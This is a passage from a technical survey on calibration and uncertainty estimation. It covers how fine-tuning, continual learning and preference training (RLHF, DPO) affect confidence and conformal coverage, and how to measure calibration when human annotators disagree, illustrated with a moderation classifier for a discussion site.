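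The result depends on accepting those frequencies as the truth, and it is debatable whether a model that names Elsa and Anna equally often knows less than one that names Elsa twice as often. Those who define epistemic uncertainty as disagreement between models can also object that an ensemble whose members contradict each other is uncertain even if its average happens to be right. Neither objection shows that the estimates can identify wrong answers to ambiguous questions.

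Later work, such as *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) on language models, has begun to examine the sources of uncertainty separately. The method of Nahum and colleagues addresses questions that can be read in several ways, so it does not solve the problem of clear questions with several correct answers.

### Ranking posts and choosing what to label

An uncertainty estimate can rank cases usefully even if its values have no reliable scale. In Kirsch's experiment with handwritten digits, widening the networks lowered mutual information but made it slightly better for detecting unfamiliar images. Mucsányi and colleagues withheld each method's most uncertain predictions on ImageNet and measured the accuracy of the rest. Averaged over all levels of withholding, accuracy was above 91% for every method except Mahalanobis. But few methods beat an ordinary single network, so a site that uses uncertainty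 only to send doubtful posts to a moderator may not need the split.

Mutual information is better justified when the site must choose which posts to label. Bickford Smith and colleagues say it is useful because it approximates how much the next label would reduce uncertainty about the model's parameters. This can be worth knowing even if the estimate of what unlimited data would achieve is poor. But mutual information is not the ideal criterion for improving predictions, since a label can be informative about parameters that hardly affect predictions on the posts the site cares about.

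If the site can pay for 200 verdicts a month, it can rank the new posts by mutual information and send the top 200 to readers. Halving every value would not change which posts it sends. To find out whether the ranking helps, the site can train a second classifier with verdicts on 200 randomly chosen posts and compare the two classifiers on a separate random sample.

A rule that holds back every post above 0.3 bits is much more fragile. Wider networks or a different grouping of the ensemble can shrink the values even if the posts don't change. If the values halved, the rule would let through every post that previously scored between 0.3 and 0.6 bits. After an update that shrinks the values, the site has to refit the threshold on labelled posts.

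## What successive fine-tuning does to calibration

An update can make a classifier's confidence wrong without changing any of its answers. Accuracy depends only on which label has the highest raw score, but confidence also depends on how far that score is above the others. An update can widen or narrow this gap on many inputs without changing the top label.

Suppose the discussion site's classifier is calibrated and classifies 1,000 posts. Its confidence is 0.875 on 800 of them and 0.65 on the other 200, so it is right on 700 + 130 = 830. As in the earlier example, the prediction set contains every label with a probability of at least 0.30. The 800 posts get one label each, which is correct for 700 of them. The 200 posts get both labels, so their sets always contain the reader's verdict, and overall coverage is 90%. An update then doubles all the raw scores, which raises confidence from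 0.875 to 0.98 and from 0.65 to 0.78. On the 200 posts, the probability of the less likely label falls to 0.22, so that label drops out of the set.

| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 83% | 83% |
| ECE | 0 | 10.9% |
| Coverage with the stale threshold | 90% | 83% |

The training loss tends to push scores apart, as Guo and colleagues suggested, though real updates don't move all scores in proportion. Accuracy drops only when scores have moved far enough to change the top-scoring label. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) reports that calibration worsened before accuracy fell in repeated training on machine-generated data. It suggests that probability moves gradually towards wrong answers while the right ones still score highest.

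### A bound on the loss of coverage

Coverage can also fall because the posts or the verdicts have changed. *Continual Calibration* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) derives a bound that separates this cause from changes in the model. As before, a high score marks an unlikely label, and the prediction set contains every label that scores no more than a threshold q. Coverage, written F(model, data), is therefore the share of cases in which the true label scores q or less.

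1. Write the loss of coverage as the sum of two differences, F(old model, old data) − F(new model, old data) and F(new model, old data) − F(new model, new data). The middle terms cancel. The first difference is the drift of the model, and the second is the drift of the data.
2. Suppose the update changes no score by more than η. A true label that scored q − η or less still scores q or less, so only cases with old scores between q − η and q can drop out. If the density of the old scores is at most M, their share is at most M × η.
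3. Assume that η is at most L × d, where d is the distance between the old and new parameters and L limits how strongly the scores react to them.
4. The total variation distance between two distributions, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. "The set contains the true label" is one such event, so the drift of the data costs at most TV.

Together, these steps give

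loss of coverage ≤ M × L × d + TV(old data, new data).

For example, suppose an update moves no score by more than 0.1, and 4% of posts had old scores at most 0.1 below the threshold. The model's drift then lowers coverage by at most 4 percentage points. Suppose also that readers now accept 60% instead of 80% of a type of joke that makes up a quarter of all posts. The posts are the same, but the data include readers' verdicts, so the total variation distance is 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05. Coverage that started at 90% is therefore at least 90% − 4% − 5% = 81%.

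*Rolling Conformal Prediction in Sequential Model Training* (2026) also uses total variation distance to limit the loss when the data drift from case to case. The bound of Shihab and colleagues covers the worst case, in which every score near the threshold moves in the harmful direction, but in practice many moves cancel out. L is also hard to know for a large network, and two updates of the same size d can affect the scores very differently. The site can measure the first difference directly by running both versions on the same held-out posts with the old verdicts and threshold, but it needs new verdicts to measure the second.

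### A fixed model on changed data

If the model stays the same, only drift in the data can change its calibration. The main precedent for this case is the large 2019 comparison by Ovadia and colleagues, mentioned earlier. Shihab and colleagues report that calibration suffered in that comparison even where accuracy partly held up.

*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tests five classifiers for chronic kidney disease with a coverage target of 90%. Coverage was between 80% and 98% on test data from the original source, but fell to between 21% and 25% on hospital records from elsewhere.

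In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the language model Llama3-8B on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. They tested it on ARC-Easy and three other sets.

| Test questions | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 92.8% | 6.5% |
| SciQ (science) | 92.4% | 6.7% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science) | 79.8% | 18.3% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 72.1% | 25.4% |

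When a model is overconfident in every bin, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus ECE. Assuming that was the case here, average confidence was between 97% and 99% on all four sets, so it hardly changed even though accuracy fell by up to 21 points.

### Image classifiers trained on a series of tasks

Continual learning researchers train a model on one task after another and test how much of the earlier tasks it retains. In *Calibration of Continual Learning Models*, Li, Piccoli and colleagues (2024) used four benchmarks for what they describe as the first empirical study of calibration methods in this setting.

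- Split MNIST has ten handwritten digits, in five tasks of two digits each.
- Split CIFAR100 has photographs in 100 classes, in ten tasks of ten classes each.
- EuroSAT has satellite images of ten types of land, in five tasks of two types each.
- Atari has frames from five video games, one game per task. The correct answer is the action that a trained game-playing network chose.

Plain fine-tuning used only data from the current task. Replay added a small store of examples from earlier tasks. DER++, a variant of replay, also stored the model's raw scores for those examples and penalised later versions of the model for departing from them. Joint training, included for comparison, used data from all the tasks at once. The table gives accuracy and ten-bin ECE on the test data of all tasks, measured after training on the last task and averaged over three runs.

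| Accuracy / ECE (%) | Split MNIST | Split CIFAR100 | EuroSAT | Atari |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 93.0 / 4.5 | 64.4 / 14.6 | 91.5 / 4.5 | 55.1 / 2.2 |
| DER++ | 92.7 / 2.0 | 35.2 / 36.5 | 77.4 / 11.3 | 32.4 / 12.5 |
| Replay | 91.0 / 3.8 | 40.4 / 38.4 | 80.6 / 11.1 | 29.3 / 48.9 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 19.9 / 70.3 | 7.9 / 72.4 | 19.8 / 76.6 | 20.6 / 34.6 |

Plain fine-tuning had the highest ECE on the first three benchmarks, but its accuracy also collapsed. On Split MNIST and EuroSAT, it scored about 20%, which is what a model would get if it only predicted the last two classes it learned. These results show that the model stayed confident after forgetting most of its classes, but not that its calibration failed before its accuracy did.

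If a model is overconfident in every confidence bin, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. On Split CIFAR100, this sum is about 79% for joint training, 79% for replay and 80% for plain fine-tuning, although their accuracies are 64%, 40% and 8%. So if these models were overconfident in every bin, their average confidence was nearly the same, and the 24-point rise in ECE from joint training to replay reflects only the 24-point fall in accuracy.

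Atari does not fit this pattern. Replay was more accurate than plain fine-tuning there, yet its ECE was 14 points higher, so its confidence must also have been higher. This may have happened because replay trained repeatedly on the same 4,000 stored frames, which would raise confidence on examples the network had already memorised. DER++ used a store of the same size but also trained the network to match its earlier raw scores, and its ECE was only 12.5%. Li and colleagues did not test this explanation.

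Training in sequence does not always harm calibration. On Split MNIST, both replay methods had a lower ECE than joint training, with almost the same accuracy.

Average ECE over all tasks at the end of training can also hide one badly calibrated task, or a period of poor calibration that later training corrected. *DATS* (2025) therefore measures ECE on each task after each update. *T-CIL* (2025) addresses a related problem, the shortage of held-out examples from old tasks for recalibration.

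### Language models with stale thresholds

Shihab and colleagues studied language models rather than image models, and measured coverage rather than ECE. They fine-tuned five models, with 410 million to 8 billion parameters, on eight sequences of tasks. Seven sequences used classification or multiple-choice questions on subjects such as law, medicine and the news. The eighth, on writing code, was exploratory. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. They set thresholds for 90% coverage and kept them fixed while the models changed.

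By the end of the seven classification sequences, the models had lost an average of 20.6 points of coverage and 5.4 points of accuracy. In the paper's most emphasised case, Llama-3 8B's coverage on the GLUE language tests fell from 92% to 61%, while its accuracy stayed within three points of its starting value.

Shihab and colleagues then looked for the cause in one model, Pythia-1.4B, on the GLUE sequence. For every task and training step, they measured the shift in the distribution of scores as the largest vertical gap between the old and new cumulative curves. This gap explained 89% of the variance in the change in coverage, while the change in accuracy explained 18%.

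They also tested ten methods for protecting accuracy on earlier tasks, using Llama-3 8B and a sequence that mixes several kinds of change. The table shows five of the methods.

| Method | Accuracy loss (points) | Coverage loss (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 8.3 | 33.1 |
| Synaptic intelligence (protects parameters important for earlier tasks) | 4.6 | 29.7 |
| PackNet (reserves parameters for each task) | 3.5 | 30.2 |
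| Replay, storing 1% of examples | 3.2 | 25.3 |
| CODA-Prompt (learns added prompts) | 2.0 | 22.9 |
| Replay, storing 5% of examples | 1.7 | 22.8 |

With all ten methods, coverage still fell by 22.8 to 30.2 points. The methods removed 45% to 80% of the accuracy loss but only 9% to 31% of the coverage loss. The rank correlation between the two losses was 0.89, so the methods that protected accuracy best also tended to lose the least coverage. Refitting the thresholds after each update removed most of the coverage loss, which therefore came mainly from outdated thresholds.

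### Doubts about the coverage results

This is a single preprint, and its most striking example is weak. After Pythia-1.4B was fine-tuned on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, its coverage on the unrelated task MNLI fell from 87% to 34%, while its accuracy changed by only two points. MNLI asks which of three relations holds between two sentences, so guessing scores about 33%. The model scored 30% before any fine-tuning, so it had little accuracy to lose. A model that knows nothing about the task reaches 87% coverage only if its prediction sets contain about 2.6 of the three labels on average, and sets of one label would give it about 33%. We would therefore expect a fall like this if the sets had shrunk from nearly all the labels to one. A site that had promised 90% coverage would still have failed to provide it, but the example does not show that coverage gives early warning of a fall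 in accuracy.

The model was also near chance on other GLUE tasks, scoring 0.39 on QNLI and 0.49 on RTE, which each have two roughly equal classes. Whether accuracy is near chance also matters for Llama-3 8B, because coverage can fall without any change in accuracy when prediction sets shrink from two labels to one. On a two-class task, this can lower coverage from 90% to 60% for a model with 60% accuracy, but only from 90% to 88% for a model with 88% accuracy.

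Coverage did not decline steadily either. The table shows Pythia-1.4B after each step of the GLUE sequence, in one training run.

| Coverage after training on | SST-2 | MRPC | CoLA | MNLI | QNLI | RTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all six tasks | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| MNLI | 0.34 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

At the end of this sequence, average coverage was 0.93, above the target. Yet the paper's main results, averaged over three runs, show a coverage loss of 15 points for the same model at the same point. Variation between runs is unlikely to explain the difference, since the standard deviation of such losses is typically one to three points. Task order also affects the coverage loss, which had a standard deviation of 4.1 points over five random orders.

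The thresholds in this run seem to date from before any fine-tuning. Right after the model trained on CoLA, its coverage on CoLA was only 0.72, which would be very unlikely with a threshold fitted at that point. The PackNet result also suggests this, because later training should not change the parameters PackNet has reserved for an earlier task. If so, the run measures drift since the original model, not since the last update, and a site that fits a threshold after training on each task might see smaller losses in coverage.

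The comparison of 89% with 18% is less informative than it looks, because the change in coverage and the score drift are calculated from the same two cumulative curves. The change in coverage is the gap between the curves at the threshold, and score drift is measured as the largest gap anywhere along them. These two measures are therefore bound to be related, while coverage and accuracy have no such mathematical link. The result supports the view that scores can move while answers stay the same, but it does not show why they move. Shihab and colleagues suggest that larger models have sharper probabilities, so a small change in parameters shifts their scores further. Llama-3 8B did lose the most coverage, 24.6 points on average, but the smallest model lost 20.7 points, more than the two models next in size (17.9 and 17.6).

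The summary figures are also slightly inconsistent. The paper reports that coverage losses averaged 3.4 times the accuracy losses, but the ratios for its 35 individual classification results average about 4.1. The mechanism follows from the definitions of coverage and accuracy, and the losses are large enough to take seriously, but another group needs to confirm their size with models that start well above chance.

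### Early and late checkpoints of one run

The same drift can occur within a single round of training. Xie and colleagues measured ECE at checkpoints, copies of a model saved at successive stages of training. For an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs (passes through the training data), ECE was lowest at epoch 60, then rose while accuracy improved only slightly. They saw the same pattern when fine-tuning language models on SciQ.

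| Model | Accuracy, early → late | ECE, early → late |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 93.0% → 93.4% | 2.8% → 6.3% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 95.3% → 96.7% | 2.4% → 3.1% |

SciQ's test set has only 1,000 questions, and Xie and colleagues used 20 bins, so the rise for Qwen could easily be due to chance. Chance is unlikely to explain the larger rise for Llama. Choosing the early checkpoint for its low ECE on validation data may also exaggerate the pattern, because the lowest point on a noisy curve is partly due to chance.

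Xie and colleagues also examined which images the model became more confident about. They divided the CIFAR-10 images by the early checkpoint's confidence. Confidence stayed high on the images where it started high, and on the others it rose with further training until it nearly matched. This supports the idea that training pushes scores apart on cases the model was initially unsure about. It also suggests a risk for a site that fine-tunes every month on similar posts, since each update in effect continues the same run. However, the experiments cover only single runs, and new posts could also correct some of the errors.

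### Confidence in generated text

Fine-tuning can also change how well confidence ranks answers by quality. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tests this with six language models, 12 confidence scores and three tasks: translation, answering questions about a text, and mathematics. It withholds the answers with the lowest confidence first and measures how fast the average quality of the rest improves. The resulting measure is 1 if confidence ranks answers as well as their true quality would, and 0 if it ranks them no better than chance. It captures ranking rather than calibration in the sense of ECE, so adding 10 points to every confidence would leave it unchanged.

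After fine-tuning, the ranking was worse in 112 of the 216 combinations (statistically significant in 43) and better in 104 (significant in 47). The paper concludes that nobody can predict the direction in advance, but its results suggest that the nearly even split may be largely an artefact. In all 18 combinations of model and task, average token probability and average token entropy changed by similar amounts in opposite directions, for example by +0.626 and −0.638 for one model on questions about a text. High entropy means low confidence, so this is what one would see if the analysis had not reversed the sign of entropy, in which case the two scores agree.

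For token probability alone, ranking improved in 13 of the 18 combinations and got worse in five, four of them in mathematics. Much of the change seems to come at the start of training, when a general model first learns to produce the kind of answer the task requires. Between the first and last epochs, only two of the 110 declines were significant.

A model can get better at ranking its answers by confidence and still be miscalibrated. From one epoch to the next, token probability rose for 53% of Llama 3.1-8B's answers to questions about a text, but in only 8% of all cases did the answer also improve. In some datasets, token probability had a small but significant link to similarity with the training examples. The model can therefore become more confident in an answer because it resembles the training data, even when the answer is no more accurate.

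Stated confidence can also deteriorate. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) measures the Brier score of stated confidence on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. The score generally got worse after fine-tuning on other tasks, most of all with the standard method. Some alternative methods limited the damage, but models trained with them learned the new task much less well. Because the Brier score also depends on resolution, or how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, part of the deterioration may be lost resolution rather than miscalibration.

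ECE can even fall while confidence becomes more extreme. *The Illusion of Certainty: Decoupling Capability and Calibration in On-Policy Distillation* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026; not the paper by Tomov and colleagues) studies a method in which a model learns from a copy of itself that has extra information, such as a worked solution. That information can make the copy nearly certain, and the model learns to imitate this certainty without having the information. On science questions, the training raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 31% to 49% and its average stated confidence from 90% to 97%. ECE fell from 0.587 to 0.486 because accuracy rose more than confidence. If the site monitored only ECE, it would record an improvement, although the model still got about half its answers wrong and now stated near certainty on average.

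## What training on human preferences does to calibration

The fine-tuning in the last section mostly used correct answers as targets, but most language models also go through preference training, usually reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The discussion site would start from a pretrained model and take three steps to train the model that explains removals to users.

1. Train the model on example requests with good answers. This is instruction tuning.
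2. Ask raters to compare pairs of answers, and train a second network, the reward model, to give the preferred answer of each pair a higher score.
3. Let the language model generate answers, and use a reinforcement learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimisation (PPO), to make high-scoring answers more probable.

The third step maximises

average reward − β × KL(new model, instruction-tuned model).

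KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, so the second term penalises the model for moving away from its starting point. At the optimum, each answer's probability is its old probability times exp(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

Suppose that for one kind of post, explanation A is right in 60% of cases and explanation B in 40%, and the text doesn't show which is right. A calibrated model gives A a probability of 0.60. The raters know the facts and always prefer the right explanation, so A wins 60% of comparisons. The standard reward model then scores A higher than B by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The optimal probability of A becomes 0.99 with β = 0.1 and 0.69 even with β = 1, although A is still right in only 60% of cases.

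Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on preference pairs without a reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, compared with a frozen copy of the starting model. With the same comparisons and the same β, it has the same optimum as training with a reward model. If the site has only one comparison for a pair, the loss on that pair keeps falling as the preferred answer's relative probability rises.

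### Why the reward does not favour accurate confidence

Pretraining minimizes the negative log-likelihood, which is lowest on average when the model predicts the true probabilities. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, argue that this makes pretrained models calibrated as a by-product. If a model were right on only 60% of the questions it answered with 70% confidence, it could lower its loss by reducing that confidence, and training should find such an easy improvement. They prove part of this argument and conjecture the rest. The argument also requires that the model can predict how probable each answer is before it starts writing, which would explain why writing out the reasoning first harms calibration.

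If a model answers A with probability p and B otherwise, its average reward is p × reward(A) + (1 − p) × reward(B). When A has the higher reward, this average is highest at p = 1, however small A's advantage is, and only the KL penalty keeps p below 1. Stated confidence has a similar problem when the reward depends only on whether the answer is right. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that an answer then gets the same reward at 51% confidence as at 99%.

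### Which stage does the damage

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) was the first prominent report that calibration can worsen after training on human preferences. GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining but much less so after RLHF, although both versions did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions. Later studies disagree about which training stage causes the decline in calibration.

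*On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) followed LLaMA-7B through instruction tuning and then PPO. Instruction tuning generally raised ECE, and more epochs raised it further. Machine-generated instructions harmed calibration more than those written by volunteers, possibly because they were less varied. PPO did not significantly worsen calibration further. In contrast, *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) measured an ECE of 14% to 20% in four models after preference training, and attributed the miscalibration to that training.

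| Study | Models | Source of confidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | LLaMA-7B | Next-token probability | Instruction tuning does the harm |
| Xiao and colleagues | Four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters | Probability of the answer letter | High ECE after preference training |
| Nakkiran and colleagues | Three versions of Mistral-7B | Agreement in meaning among sampled answers | The DPO version is worse than the pretrained and instruction-tuned ones |

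The first two findings conflict less than they seem to. Zhu and colleagues applied PPO to a model after instruction tuning had already harmed its calibration. They used LoRA for the PPO step, which had limited the harm in their instruction-tuning experiments. GPT-4, rather than people, ranked the answers. Their result therefore doesn't show that preference training is harmless for a well-calibrated model.

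Xiao and colleagues chose their four models partly because they were badly calibrated, and left out the official Llama-3.1-8B because its calibration was decent, so the range of 14% to 20% is not typical of all such models. They list Vicuna-7B as trained by RLHF, but their appendix describes only fine-tuning on 125,000 user-shared conversations. If that is all the training it had, its ECE of 14% supports Zhu and colleagues.

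The Mistral comparison is harder to reconcile with the PPO result, and so is *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), which trained Qwen3-4B in several ways on the same data. Supervised training gave good calibration, while reinforcement learning and DPO made it worse. The rejected answers for DPO were random wrong labels or empty strings, so the experiment tests the training objective rather than the effect of human preferences. The supervised model was also trained on examples of the tasks it was tested on, whereas Zhu and colleagues used general instructions. Supervised training may improve calibration on the tasks it covers and worsen it on others.

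Almost all of this evidence comes from small open models. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that GPT-4's answers to medical exam questions were right 93% of the time when their average probability was 0.96, compared with 55% for GPT-3.5 at a similar probability. This suggests that a more capable model can be much better calibrated, but it compares two models rather than two stages of training. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that standard training will keep degrading calibration because evaluators generally do not measure it.

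### Reward models that favour confident wording

One proposed cause is the reward model. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added a random confidence score, either low (0 to 3) or high (7 to 10), to each answer in pairs of preferred and rejected answers. When two copies of the same answer differed only in this score, the reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the copy with the higher score, even when raters had rejected that answer.

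They then tested whether this bias makes language models overconfident. They added a request for a confidence score to a quarter of the single-turn training prompts. They ran PPO on these prompts with the original reward model and with one they had fine-tuned to favour high confidence on preferred answers and low confidence on rejected ones. The method that uses the fine-tuned reward model is called PPO-M. The table shows the results for Llama3-8B when it answered without reasoning first.

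| ECE / accuracy (%) | Before PPO | Plain PPO | PPO with confidence requests, original reward model | PPO-M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science) | 9.3 / 87.3 | 6.8 / 91.1 | 9.6 / 90.4 | 2.7 / 89.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 20.8 / 71.8 | 17.3 / 76.4 | 22.2 / 77.5 | 12.1 / 77.1 |
| TruthfulQA | 46.1 / 41.1 | 42.5 / 46.5 | 54.8 / 44.1 | 39.9 / 47.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86.1 / 12.2 | 88.4 / 11.0 | 89.5 / 10.5 | 83.9 / 11.9 |

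The last two columns give the cleanest comparison because only the reward model differs. With direct answers, PPO-M had lower ECE on all six question sets for both Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B. This is good evidence that the bias helps make stated confidence too high. It does not explain overconfidence in token probabilities, which can change independently of stated confidence.

Plain PPO had mixed effects on ECE, although Leng and colleagues write that it worsened calibration. For Llama3-8B's direct answers, ECE fell on four of the six sets. For Mistral-7B, it rose on five, by at most 1.7 points. Accuracy plus ECE, the last section's estimate of average confidence, rose in all twelve cases. So PPO probably raised stated confidence, but Llama3-8B's accuracy often rose by more.

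A low ECE after PPO-M doesn't always mean the stated confidence is useful. On SciQ, PPO-M reduced Mistral-7B's ECE to 1.1%, from 9.7% with plain PPO, but the AUROC for separating right from wrong answers fell from 0.55 to 0.51. The model's average confidence was close to its accuracy, but its confidence in a particular answer was almost no help in predicting whether that answer was correct.

### Rewards that score confidence directly

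Leng and colleagues also tried leaving the reward model alone and changing the reward. Their second method, PPO-C, removes the stated confidence c from the answer, scores the answer alone to get r, and then computes

adjusted reward = r + 2 × (r − recent average of r) × (c − 0.5).

The model gets a larger reward for stating high confidence when its answer scores above average, and low confidence when it scores below average. On CommonsenseQA, this reward scheme reduced Llama3-8B's ECE to 4.6%, with 77.0% accuracy. On GSM8K, the model was still right only 10% of the time, though its average stated confidence was about 91%.

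The formula does not reward accurate confidence either. The adjusted reward changes in a straight line with c, so a model that expects an above-average score earns most by stating 100%, and one that expects a below-average score earns most by stating 0%. A proper scoring rule avoids this. Let y be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and set the reward to y − (c − y)², which subtracts the Brier score. If the answer is right with probability q, the expected reward is

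q² − (c − q)².

This is highest when c equals q, where its value is q², so choosing the answer most likely to be right still gives the highest expected reward. However, such a reward requires a known correct answer to every training question, while PPO-M and PPO-C need only preference data. Preferences are easier to collect for the site's explanations.

### Probability concentrated on one option

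Xiao and colleagues propose preference collapse as a different cause. As in the example with explanations A and B, training on pairs can push the probability of the preferred answer above the share of comparisons it wins. They argue that this effect carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the models put most of their probability on one letter whether or not it is correct.

Their reliability diagrams show the expected overconfidence, but their experiments did not vary the amount of collapse while holding the rest of training fixed. *TUR-DPO* (2026) offers some indirect support. It accounts for each pair's uncertainty during training and reports a lower ECE and Brier score than ordinary DPO. However, its confidence values come partly from separate verifier and judge models, so they don't directly measure the language model's own confidence.

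Xiao and colleagues' remedy, calibration-aware fine-tuning, trains the model on the correct letters of 3,000 multiple-choice questions. This reduces overconfidence because the training loss, negative log-likelihood, heavily penalises confident wrong answers. A second version raises accuracy much more by also training on the text of the questions, and it adds a penalty for miscalibration. It groups the questions by the model's confidence, measures each group's accuracy, and uses the penalty to pull the model's confidence towards that accuracy.

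| ECE / accuracy (%) | After preference training | Temperature scaling | Fine-tuned on letters | Fine-tuned on questions too, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 19.5 / 62.3 | 11.3 / 62.3 | 2.4 / 64.1 | 9.0 / 83.4 |
| Vicuna-7B | 14.2 / 43.4 | 6.0 / 43.4 | 3.8 / 44.8 | 4.7 / 60.2 |
| Olmo2-7B | 15.6 / 62.1 | 6.7 / 62.1 | 5.4 / 66.1 | 9.9 / 85.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 20.1 / 63.3 | 8.0 / 63.3 | 6.5 / 65.1 | 9.8 / 83.0 |

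These results are for 2,000 test questions from the same three datasets as the training questions. A perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 2.4% on such a test. The advantage over temperature scaling is less certain because it depends on the number of bins. With 14 bins instead of 10, fine-tuning on letters had the lower ECE in five of eight comparisons, some of them on another dataset. The fine-tuning did little harm to the models' other answers, which GPT-4 chose over the original models' answers in 46% to 62% of cases.

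### The accuracy threshold

Xiao and colleagues explain the difference between the two versions with a threshold. The threshold is the highest accuracy that current methods could achieve in a model with an ECE of 0.

- Below it, in the calibratable regime, a model can reach an ECE of 0 without losing accuracy.
- Above it, in the non-calibratable regime, no model has an ECE of 0, so the extra accuracy comes at a cost in calibration.

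They also derive an upper limit for class-wise ECE of twice the distance between a model's accuracy and the threshold, and regard models above this limit as poorly trained. If the threshold were 60%, a model with 50% accuracy could have a class-wise ECE from 0 to 20%. A model with 70% accuracy would have the same upper limit, but its class-wise ECE could not be 0.

The 60% is only an illustration, and Xiao and colleagues leave open how to find the threshold for a real model. A model that knew every answer would have an accuracy of 100% and an ECE of 0, so the threshold is not a limit of calibration itself. They infer from their results that preference-trained models are usually below the threshold, and that the second version pushes them above it. But the accuracy gains may not reflect general knowledge, since Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B gained 21 points on the three datasets it was trained on and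 only two on ARC-Challenge.

In this experiment, the penalty itself barely changed ECE for three of the four models and lowered their accuracy by 3 to 8 points. For Vicuna-7B, it reduced ECE from 12.2% to 4.7%, but accuracy fell from 83% to 60%. When Xiao and colleagues trained on the penalty alone, Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B reached an ECE of 0.02% with an accuracy of 25%, the same as random guessing with four options. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) tries to avoid this outcome by optimising two objectives together, one that suppresses overconfidence and one that preserves the model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

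## Calibration against human judgements that differ and change

Most of the results in the last two sections come from questions with one correct answer. On the discussion site, readers' verdicts decide what is correct, and readers disagree. Suppose 60% of readers find a post acceptable and the classifier gives "acceptable" a probability of 0.6. If each label is the verdict of one randomly drawn reader, as it has been so far, the classifier is right on 60% of posts like this one and its gap is zero. Many datasets instead label each post with the majority verdict of several readers. All these posts then get the label "acceptable", so the classifier is always right on them and its gap is 0.4.

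### Majority labels

In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) distinguishes plausible differences between annotators from errors such as lapses of attention. Annotators can differ because a text is ambiguous, they are unsure, they truly disagree, or several answers are right, and a majority vote hides these differences. Plank also finds that most papers proposing methods for learning from such differences still test those methods against a single label per text.

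The majority label also depends on how many readers the site asks. If 60% of all readers accept a post, the probability that a majority of a random panel accepts it is 0.65 for a panel of 3, 0.85 for 25 and 0.98 for 101. On posts like this, a classifier that outputs 0.6 has a calibration gap of 0.05 with the smallest panel and 0.38 with the largest, though neither the classifier nor the readers have changed. The site should therefore use the same panel size when comparing ECE before and after an update.

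Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, argue that ECE against majority labels is unsound.

1. A classifier that predicts exactly what share of people would choose each label should count as perfectly calibrated.
2. Its most probable label is always the majority label, so its accuracy is 100%.
3. Where people disagree, its average confidence is below 100%.
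4. Its ECE is therefore above zero, and it could reach zero only by overstating how much people agree.

They tested this on ChaosNLI, in which each pair of sentences has 100 verdicts from annotators on whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it, or does neither. On about 1,500 pairs, they compared RoBERTa, a language model fine-tuned for this task, with an "oracle" that outputs the observed share of each verdict. The last two columns of the table give average distances from the human verdicts, which are explained below.

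| | Accuracy | ECE | Entropy error | Distribution error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.74 | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| RoBERTa with temperature scaling | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Oracle | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

The oracle has the highest ECE of the three. Since it is always right, an ECE of 0.25 means the majority label had 75% of the votes on average. ChaosNLI consists of pairs on which at most three of five earlier annotators had agreed, so the effect should be smaller on ordinary data.

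Whether the argument of Baan and colleagues succeeds depends on how the probability is used. If the site publishes a post whenever most readers accept it, the site needs the probability that most readers accept it. For a post with a known acceptance rate of 60%, that probability is 1, not the oracle's 0.6, so ECE against majority labels is a reasonable measure. If the site wants to know how many readers will object, it needs the acceptance rate itself, and the argument applies.

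### Comparing predictions with the shares

Baan and colleagues propose three measures that compare each prediction with the human verdicts on the same text.

- The distribution error, DistCE, is the total variation distance between the predicted probabilities and the observed shares. With two classes, it is the difference between the predicted and observed share for either class.
- The entropy error, EntCE, is the entropy of the prediction minus the entropy of the shares. A negative value means that the model is more certain than the verdicts justify. (The table averages its absolute value.)
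- The ranking score, RankCS, is the proportion of texts on which the model puts the classes in the same order as the annotators do.

Suppose a classifier gives a probability of 0.9 to a post that 60% of readers accept. The classifier's DistCE on this post is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, and its EntCE is 0.47 − 0.97 = −0.50 bits. A classifier that gives the post a probability of 0.4 has an EntCE of 0 even though it favours the label that only 40% of readers chose, so EntCE alone can't show whether a classifier agrees with readers.

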